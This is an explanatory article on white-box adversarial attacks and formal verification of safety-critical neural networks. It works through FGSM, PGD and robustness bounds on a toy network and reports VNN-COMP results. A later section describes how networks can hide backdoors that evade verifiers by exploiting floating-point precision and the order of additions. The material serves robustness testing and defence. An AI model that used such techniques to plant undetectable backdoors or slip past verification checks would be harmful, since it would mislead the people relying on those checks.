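# White-box adversarial attacks in the verification and adversarial training of safety-critical neural networks

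## Adversarial examples, local robustness and levels of access

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a machine learning model give a wrong output. A white-box adversarial attack uses the model's architecture, weights and gradients to search for such an input. Developers run these attacks to look for failures in a neural network before anyone relies on it, and they train the network on the adversarial examples they find to make it harder to fool.

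Both uses matter most where a wrong output can injure someone. A network that reads chest X-rays or recognises road signs will receive images that differ slightly from those in its test set, for example because of sensor noise or deliberate alteration. Its developers want to know whether any change below a given size can flip the output. Verification software can sometimes settle this with a proof, but it often needs a prohibitive amount of computing time. An attack usually needs far less and can find failures, but it cannot show that there are none.

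### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image network, the input is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The network turns this list into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. If a road-sign network gives a photograph scores of 4.1 for "stop", 2.6 for "yield" and 0.3 for "speed limit", it predicts "stop".

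Layers of simple units connect the input to the scores. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In verification research that function is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines a ReLU network as one built only from sums, multiplications by constants and ReLUs. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the scores change linearly with the input. The difficulty comes from the number of ways the units can switch.

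Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, the list of rates at which the network's error changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per input value, giving the rate at which the output rises or falls as that value increases. If the number for a pixel is −3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.03. A single backward pass through the network computes the numbers for all the pixels.

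### Where adversarial examples came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to alter photographs in barely visible ways that changed the class predicted by AlexNet, then a leading image network. Random noise rarely had that effect. Other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

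*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early instances of adversarial attacks to 1988, with work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. It also credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient-based method in 2013.

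Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that invisible changes have such an effect because deep networks behave largely linearly. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. In a purely linear model, the score is the sum of each input value times its weight. If every input value moves by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the average absolute weight times the number of input values.

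A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight in a linear classifier has size 0.01, and every input value moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 5.9. A step of 1/255 is the smallest an 8-bit image can record. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by about 0.015. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are linear enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

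*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how small an adversarial change can be. The image network VGG-19 recognised a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassified the picture after a change of at most 4/255 per pixel, which a human viewer would not notice.

### Local robustness and the margin

Testing or proving anything about "slightly different" inputs requires a numerical limit on the difference. The usual limit is a perturbation radius, written ε, which is the largest amount by which any single input value may change. This way of measuring distance is called the l-infinity norm. The allowed region around an image is then a box in which each pixel value can rise or fall by up to ε, independently of the others.

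A network is locally robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if it predicts the same class for every input in the box of that radius around x. An adversarial example, also called a counterexample, is an input in the box that the network assigns to a different class than x. The box only approximates the set of changes that would not matter to a person. Marro and Lombardi concede that it simplifies human perception, but consider it adequate when ε is small enough.

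The margin makes the definition easier to compute with. It is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so the stop sign above has a margin of 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. A positive margin means the network classifies the input correctly. An input in the box with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample, although some researchers count a margin of exactly zero as safe.

For an input that the network classifies correctly, local robustness comes down to one quantity, the lowest margin anywhere in the box. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem in this form:

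lowest margin = minimum, over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, of (score of the right class at x′ − highest other score at x′)

The network is robust at x if the minimum is positive; otherwise a counterexample exists, even if no one has found it. The margin at any point in the box is an upper bound on the minimum, so each lower margin an attack finds tightens this bound, even before the margin reaches zero.

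Local robustness is a claim about every input in the box, whereas an attack looks for a single exception. As Marro and Lombardi write, the attacker's problem begins with the quantifier "there exists", while the defender's involves "for all". One counterexample refutes robustness, and anybody can check it by running the network once. Testing many harmless inputs does not prove robustness, and testing every input is infeasible. If each pixel of a mid-grey 28 by 28 image can stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, there are already 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, about 10³⁷⁴.

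### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network is robust across the whole box without checking each point. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible results: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "inconclusive" even for a robust network.

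Incomplete verifiers typically compute a lower bound on the margin over the box instead of the lowest margin. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, a positive lower bound is a proof. A negative one is inconclusive, because the true minimum may lie well above it. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that requires the least computation, passes a range of possible values for each unit from layer to layer. Complete verifiers generally use such bounds in branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until each yields a proof or a counterexample. Proofs can require a lot of computation because the number of cases can become enormous.

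Papers define "complete" differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. By this definition, an attack that returns "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, but its "robust" results are not proofs because it is not sound.

Szász and colleagues add that even the proofs of sound verifiers concern an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. A proof about the ideal network therefore may not hold for the deployed program. A counterexample that an attack finds by running the deployed program does not have this problem, at least if the program behaves the same way on every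 run.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The ways someone can search for a counterexample depend on how much they know about the network. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings the developers choose, such as the number of layers). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

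Read literally, this definition makes some familiar attacks grey-box, because the attacker has the finished network, including its weights, but has never seen the training data. Vassilev and colleagues list exactly that case under grey-box. Yet for attacks that alter the inputs of a finished model, they describe the white-box setting as full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, with no mention of data. Guo and colleagues use the same criterion.

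Under the narrower definition, a white-box attack is a search that uses the network's architecture, weights and gradients. This definition suits the testing of finished networks better, because the gradient with respect to an input can be computed from the architecture, the weights and the input, without the training data.

Black-box attacks differ in how much of the network's output the attacker can see. Some attackers can read the scores and estimate a gradient from many queries. Others see only the predicted class and must use queries to trace the boundary between classes. An attacker may also train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting images on the real target. This sometimes works because adversarial examples can transfer between networks. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical for a real adversary, and say the main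 reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

### The bracket on robust accuracy

Local robustness describes a network's behavior around a single input, so researchers rate a whole network over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and at which it is also locally robust for the chosen ε. A developer would want to know true robust accuracy, but computing it exactly is generally infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

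From below comes certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a sound verifier has proved robust. From above comes accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack found no counterexample. For the same network, test set and ε:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

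An invented test set of 100 images shows how the counting works.

| Images | What the tests found | Truly robust and correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The network misclassifies the unaltered image | No |
| 30 | The attack finds a counterexample | No |
| 14 | The attack finds nothing and the verifier reaches no verdict | Unknown |
| 48 | The verifier proves robustness | Yes |

Clean accuracy is 92%, accuracy under attack is 92 − 30 = 62%, and certified accuracy is 48%. True robust accuracy is between 48% and 62%, because 14 images remain undecided. If a stronger attack breaks 5 of them and a longer run of the verifier proves 6 more, the range shrinks to between 54% and 57%, even though the network hasn't changed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also makes the point that a stronger attack lowers the reported accuracy and so tightens the upper bound.

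Either tool can cause a wide gap. The attack may have missed a perturbation that exists, or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a loose certificate may fail on a model that is robust. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a wide gap for text classifiers built on Mamba, an architecture for long sequences, where the allowed changes are synonym swaps instead of shifts in pixel values. Three networks with ordinary training had clean accuracies between 85% and 88.5%, and kept between 50.5% and 53.5% under attack. Interval bounds certified none of their predictions, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

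A network can have a narrow gap between certified and clean accuracy and still classify poorly. In the same experiments, one IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy close to its clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 51.9%, and it put nearly every document in the same class. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust, so certified accuracy means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

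### A network with two inputs

Real image networks are too large to follow by hand, but a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLU units has all the parts that matter:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − h2 − 0.5

We can treat h1 as the score of the correct class and h2 + 0.5 as the score of the only other class, so m is the margin. At the starting input (0.6, 0.5), h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0.1, so the scores are 1.1 and 0.6. The margin is 0.5, which is positive, so the network classifies the input correctly. For a radius ε, the box contains every input with x1 within ε of 0.6 and x2 within ε of 0.5. The network is locally robust at the starting input if m is positive everywhere in the box.

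## Why complete verification is expensive

A few lines of arithmetic prove the toy network robust at a radius of 0.2, but the same procedure can exceed any practical time limit on an image classifier. This happens because some ReLU units are zero for some inputs in the box and positive for others. A complete verifier has to account for both possibilities at every such unit, so each additional unit can double the number of combinations.

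### Interval bounds and linear bounds

With ε = 0.2, x1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.7. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges forward. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 1.5, and so does h1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.5. Combining the lowest h1 with the highest h2 gives

m ≥ 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.3

This is inconclusive. The bound is too low because it combines h1 = 0.7, which requires x1 = 0.4, with h2 = 0.5, which requires x1 = 0.8. For this network, the interval bound is 0.5 − 4ε, so it proves robustness only for radii below 0.125. The true minimum margin is 0.5 − 2ε, which is positive for all radii below 0.25. The problem is worse in deep networks because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the previous layer.

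Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The sum x1 + x2 is positive everywhere in the box, so h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly. For h2, whose ReLU can switch, the verifier draws a straight line that lies on or above the ReLU over the whole range from −0.3 to 0.5:

h2 ≤ 0.625 (x1 − x2) + 0.1875

Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ 0.375 x1 + 1.625 x2 − 0.6875

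The right-hand side is lowest at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, where it equals −0.05. That is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1, but still inconclusive. The remaining error comes entirely from replacing one bent function with a straight line.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes that error by splitting the box where h2 switches.

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and m = h1 − 0.5. Since h1 is at least 0.7, m is at least 0.2.
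- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 2 x2 − 0.5. Since x2 is at least 0.3, m is at least 0.1.

The two cases cover the box and both lower bounds are positive, so the network is robust. Splitting on h1 was unnecessary because its ReLU never switches inside the box.

On a larger network, the verifier drops each case as soon as its bound turns positive and splits the others again. Once a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear within it and a linear program finds the exact minimum, which makes the method complete. But k units that can switch can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a million for twenty units and 10³⁰ for a hundred. In practice, good bounds settle most cases long before every ReLU is fixed, so the running time depends heavily on how tight the bounds are and which unit the verifier splits first.

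A set of test problems called Relusplitter isolates this effect. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between verifiers. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch inside the box. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

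α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It also adjusts the bounding lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Some verifiers split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, which works well when the network has few inputs. Others pass the problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that can switch.

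### The NP-completeness result

Probably no algorithm can avoid the explosion of cases for every network. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved that the problem remains NP-complete even when the task is only to decide whether the box of a given radius around an input contains an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier.

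NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which can be checked by confirming that it lies in the box and running the network once. "NP-complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us solve them all in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists.

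To show that the problem is this hard, Marro and Lombardi translate logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, known as 3SAT, is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. The translation works like this:

1. The network has one input per variable. The starting input is 0.5 everywhere and ε is 0.5, so the box contains every input with values between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 stands for "true", anything else for "false".
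2. Small groups of ReLUs act as logic gates. The difference of two ReLUs, scaled up, jumps from 0 to 1 across the smallest gap that the number format allows. With such jumps, an "and" gate outputs 1 when its two inputs add up to 2, and an "or" gate when they add up to at least 1.
3. The network outputs the second class if the input makes the formula true and differs from the starting input. Otherwise it outputs the first class.

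The starting input therefore always belongs to the first class, and a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. For the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)", the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) stands for a true, b false and c true. Both clauses hold, so this input is a counterexample. Since the translation takes polynomial time, a fast method that finds a counterexample whenever one exists would also solve 3SAT quickly.

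Proving robustness corresponds to showing that no assignment works, and Marro and Lombardi note that this makes it coNP-complete. A counterexample to robustness is never larger than an input image, but nobody knows a kind of evidence for robustness that is always short. A branch-and-bound proof may have to list an enormous number of cases.

An attack that never missed a counterexample would face the same NP-complete problem, and ordinary attacks avoid this difficulty only because they can miss counterexamples. Marro and Lombardi built their networks for the proof, without considering how likely training is to produce them, so the result does not describe the networks that people train. They chose a worst-case analysis partly because an average-case one would need assumptions about the training data, and average-case proofs remain very difficult outside a few special settings. Some restricted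 kinds of classifier do have fast exact algorithms. For polynomial threshold functions of degree two, Awasthi and colleagues found a polynomial-time method in 2019 that either proves robustness or returns an adversarial example.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They cite experiments in which MILP solvers became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s on, through better algorithms and hardware. Theory therefore doesn't determine how much computation it takes to verify a given trained network, so this has to be measured.

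### Measured costs in 2026

The best recent measurement comes from Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The data sets include two that are standard in this research, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes). The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give the highest possible true robust accuracy.

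| Data set and ε | Network | Timeouts | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 658 (6.58%) | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 1,433 (14.33%) | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 134 (1.34%) | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 132 (1.32%) | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
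| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 236 (2.36%) | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 401 (4.01%) | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Those runs alone used about 35 days of computing time without producing a result. Timeouts also make networks harder to compare. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's. But because some properties timed out, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% and the narrower one's as low as 66.04%, so either network could be the more robust one.

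These are also favourable conditions, because all six networks went through certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. Networks trained for accuracy alone are likely to be harder to verify. Kaulen calls verification a major bottleneck, since better certified training is of little use if establishing the guarantees takes too much computation.

The contest used 60 of these properties, ten per network. Kaulen weighted the selection towards hard cases, so 18 of the 60 had timed out in his runs. With a time limit of six hours for the whole set, α,β-CROWN solved 38, or 63.3%, and no other verifier solved more than 33.

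Manufacturers publish little about the networks they deploy in cars or scanners, so the contest's networks have to be compared with well-known published designs instead. The contest's vision transformers, image networks built on the same principle as large language models, have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A standard ViT-Base has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many. Ladner and colleagues state that the α,β-CROWN team made the contest's transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a network that locates objects in a scene, with a much smaller one. The resulting network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the usual input for YOLOv2 is 416 by 416, or 64 times as many pixels. The traffic-sign networks have up to 1.8 million parameters,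 nearly all of them restricted to +1 or −1, and take images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

The contest includes VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters that takes full-size photographs as input. The set contains only 18 properties for it, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Far fewer units can switch when one pixel changes than when the whole image does, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much computation a proof needs.

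### How fast the limits are moving

The strongest evidence against pessimism about complete verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have trained 45 small networks to issue its turn advisories. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one per advisory. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used these networks to test one of the first complete verifiers. Checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

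Across the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, almost 94%. That figure somewhat overstates what the field can do, because proposers choose problems that fit the six-hour time limit. Still, the methods improve every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a new technique in α,β-CROWN that discards parts of a case already proved safe. It cut the total running time by more than half on one family of problems about the stability of neural controllers.

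Writing a competitive verifier has also become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck first entered the contest in 2026 and came second of thirteen, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and 58 for nnenum, an older verifier from the same university that finished eleventh.

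None of this contradicts the worst-case theory. If every additional switching unit doubled the work, a verifier a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more units in the same time, and one a million times faster only about twenty. Progress has been much better than that because tighter bounds avoid most of the splitting. It is not known whether they will still do so for networks a thousand times larger, and ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, is weak evidence either way.

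### Incomplete verifiers as a middle course

When complete verification requires too much computation, a developer can use an incomplete verifier, which stops before the splitting starts. It replaces the true set of values that a network can produce with a larger, simpler set, as the straight line did for h2. Linear relaxations are fast but comparatively loose. Semidefinite relaxations, which also constrain products of unit values, are usually tighter but take far longer on deep networks.

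SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, shows roughly how much a verifier can prove with little computation. Apart from a quick attack, it uses only linear bounds and never splits. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It proved none of the 60 hard properties from Kaulen's six classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. These results somewhat understate what simple bounds can do, because the proposers of several problem sets had already removed the properties that such bounds can prove.

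Combining incomplete verifiers helps too, because one successful proof is enough to certify an image. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, ran a fast linear method first, then a slower semidefinite one only on the images that remained undecided. On a network for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the semidefinite method alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images, while the combination took 72 minutes and certified 36%. The combination certified more because the semidefinite method, though supposed to be the tighter of the two, often failed to converge, and the linear method had already certified some of the images on which it failed. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be certified for this network, so 12% remained undecided.

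Their results also depended on whether the verifier's relaxation matched the one the network's developers had used in training. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect the choice of verifier more than a weakness in the network.

### When a proof does not cover the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, set out to turn the rounding errors of deployed programs into counterexamples to finished proofs. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial MILP solver. They applied it to small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and proceeded in three steps:

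1. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust at it.
2. They used the verifier to find the point in the box with the lowest margin, which was now barely above zero.
3. They added tiny random changes to that point, staying inside the box, until the deployed program misclassified it.

One experiment tested 32 images from each of two data sets on five standard implementations of the network's convolutional layers, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, it found a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out. Every implementation failed at least once. The worst, a fast algorithm known for larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

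CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, did not make this mistake. It proved robustness at 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and at none of the dimmed ones, where its bounds were too loose to prove robustness that held by such a small margin. This looseness no longer protected it when Jia and Rinard could also design the network. They constructed one that CROWN certified as robust but that failed on all five implementations.

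Their dimmed images are deliberately at the edge of what is provable, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often rounding would overturn a proof for an ordinary photograph. This would probably happen very rarely. The risk is more serious when the network comes from someone the user does not trust. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) showed how an attacker can exploit rounding errors in a leading complete verifier's calculations to hide a backdoor, which is a planted change in the network's behaviour. Adding a very small perturbation to the network's weights defeated this particular attack.

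Szász and colleagues hid backdoors that do not depend on any error in the verifier. One unit in their network adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic the 1 is lost and the sum is 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic the sum is 1. The rest of the network uses this sum as a switch. One such network classified 98.11% of MNIST test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version was sensitive to the order of additions, which can depend on how many images the program processes at once. With one software library on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 98.11% in batches of ten and 0.11% with images processed one at a time.

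Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based backdoor, although no environment in the experiment triggered the order-based one.

Rounding complicates even the scoring of VNN-COMP. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output misses the threshold by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a rival's proof.

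Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. To test them, the contest includes 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with known answers, using essentially the translation from the NP-completeness proof.

All the ways to close the gap between proof and program are restrictive. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than necessary guarantees nothing. They suggest networks whose weights and activations take only a limited set of values, so that rounding can remove the error completely. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if it always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier copies that order, precision and rounding exactly. But many deployed systems vary the order from run to run, so a verifier would have to find the order that produces the lowest output. Szász and colleagues suspect that this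 problem is also NP-hard.

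## How white-box attacks search and what gradients save

A verifier has to account for every combination of switching ReLUs in the box. A white-box attack visits between one and a few thousand points, using the gradient at each point to choose the next. Its running time depends on how many points it visits and how long the network takes to run, not on the number of combinations.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

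Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in 2014. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

L(x, y) is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on an input x with correct class y. "Sign" keeps only whether each rate in the gradient ∇L is positive, negative or zero. Every pixel value with a nonzero rate moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, stopping at 0 or 1, the limits for a valid pixel. The size of each rate doesn't matter because the box limits each value separately.

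The usual loss is cross-entropy, which most developers also use to train classifiers. It converts the scores z into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the right class's probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j)

L = −log p(right class)

With two classes this equals log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin.

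In the toy network, both ReLUs are positive at the starting input (0.6, 0.5). The margin there is 2 x2 − 0.5, as in the branch-and-bound example, and its gradient is (0, 2). Changing x1 slightly has no effect, while lowering x2 lowers the margin twice as fast. For ε = 0.3, FGSM leaves x1 unchanged and lowers x2 by 0.3, reaching (0.6, 0.2). At that point h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.4, so m = −0.1 and the point is a counterexample. No point in the box has a lower margin. For ε = 0.2, the same step ends at (0.6, 0.3) with a margin of 0.1, so the attack fails. Branch and bound has already proved that no counterexample exists for this ε.

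FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This radius is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. At the same radius, a nonlinear network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST test images.

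### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the network exactly only until some unit switches. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir measured how much the gradient changes between an image and the edge of the box. It hardly changed along random directions. Along the direction an attack would take, it changed little over each hundredth of the path, but these changes added up. An attack can therefore use one gradient over a short distance and then has to compute a new one.

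Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Each step has the form

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

where η is the step size and P is the projection, which returns a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For a box, the projection just cuts each value off at its limits. The full procedure is:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the box.
2. Run the network forwards to get the scores and the loss, then backwards to get the gradient.
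3. Move every input value by η in the direction that raises the loss, and project.
4. Stop if the margin is zero or less. Otherwise go back to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.
5. If there is still no counterexample, restart from another random point.

Suppose PGD attacks the toy network with ε = 0.3 and η = 0.1, starting at the random point (0.35, 0.75). Since x1 is smaller than x2, h2 is zero and the gradient of the margin is (1, 1). The first step lowers both inputs, but the projection stops x1 at 0.3, the edge of the box. Four more steps lower x2 to 0.25 and the margin from 0.45 to 0. Once x2 drops below x1, h2 switches on and the gradient becomes (0, 2). The next step would take x2 to 0.15, but the projection stops it at 0.2, where the margin is −0.1, the same minimum that FGSM reached from the centre.

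The step size is harder to choose for a real network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops improving after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The paper's version of PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole box, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after 22, 41 and 57 steps. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

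### Losses that keep a usable gradient

As the probability of the right class approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. A better step size cannot fix this. Multiplying both scores of the toy network by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged but raises the margin at the starting input to 500 and shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻²¹⁴. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the input. This gradient masking makes the network look robust even though its counterexample at (0.6, 0.2) is still there.

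Carlini and Wagner avoided this in 2017 by using the margin with its sign reversed as the loss. On the rescaled toy network, the gradient of this loss is (0, −2,000), and the signed step leads to the same counterexample as before. Croce and Hein divided this loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" means scores. The road-sign scores of 4.1, 2.6 and 0.3 give a DLR loss of −1.5/3.8, or about −0.39, and multiplying all three scores by 1,000 does not change the loss.

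The comparison of losses covered 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist l-infinity attacks, and every attack ran for the same number of steps. The table shows the networks' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows results for the version of PGD that most often did best, which used a step size of ε/4 and momentum (each step carries over part of the previous one).

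| Loss | PGD, fixed step size | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin (Carlini and Wagner) | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by more than four points, while automating the step size lowered it by one or two. Some differences on single networks were large. The margin loss was 21 points worse than DLR on one network, and it was never more than 5 points better on any.

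More recent work tries to improve cross-entropy, because the margin and DLR losses ignore most of the scores. An earlier method, MIFPE, divides the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the loss, so that this gap always equals 1, a value chosen by experiment. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a better value from the rounding error. That error is limited in size, so it matters least when the scaling makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. With two classes and a gap of t, that part is proportional to t/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. The resulting loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

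### Searching for the nearest counterexample

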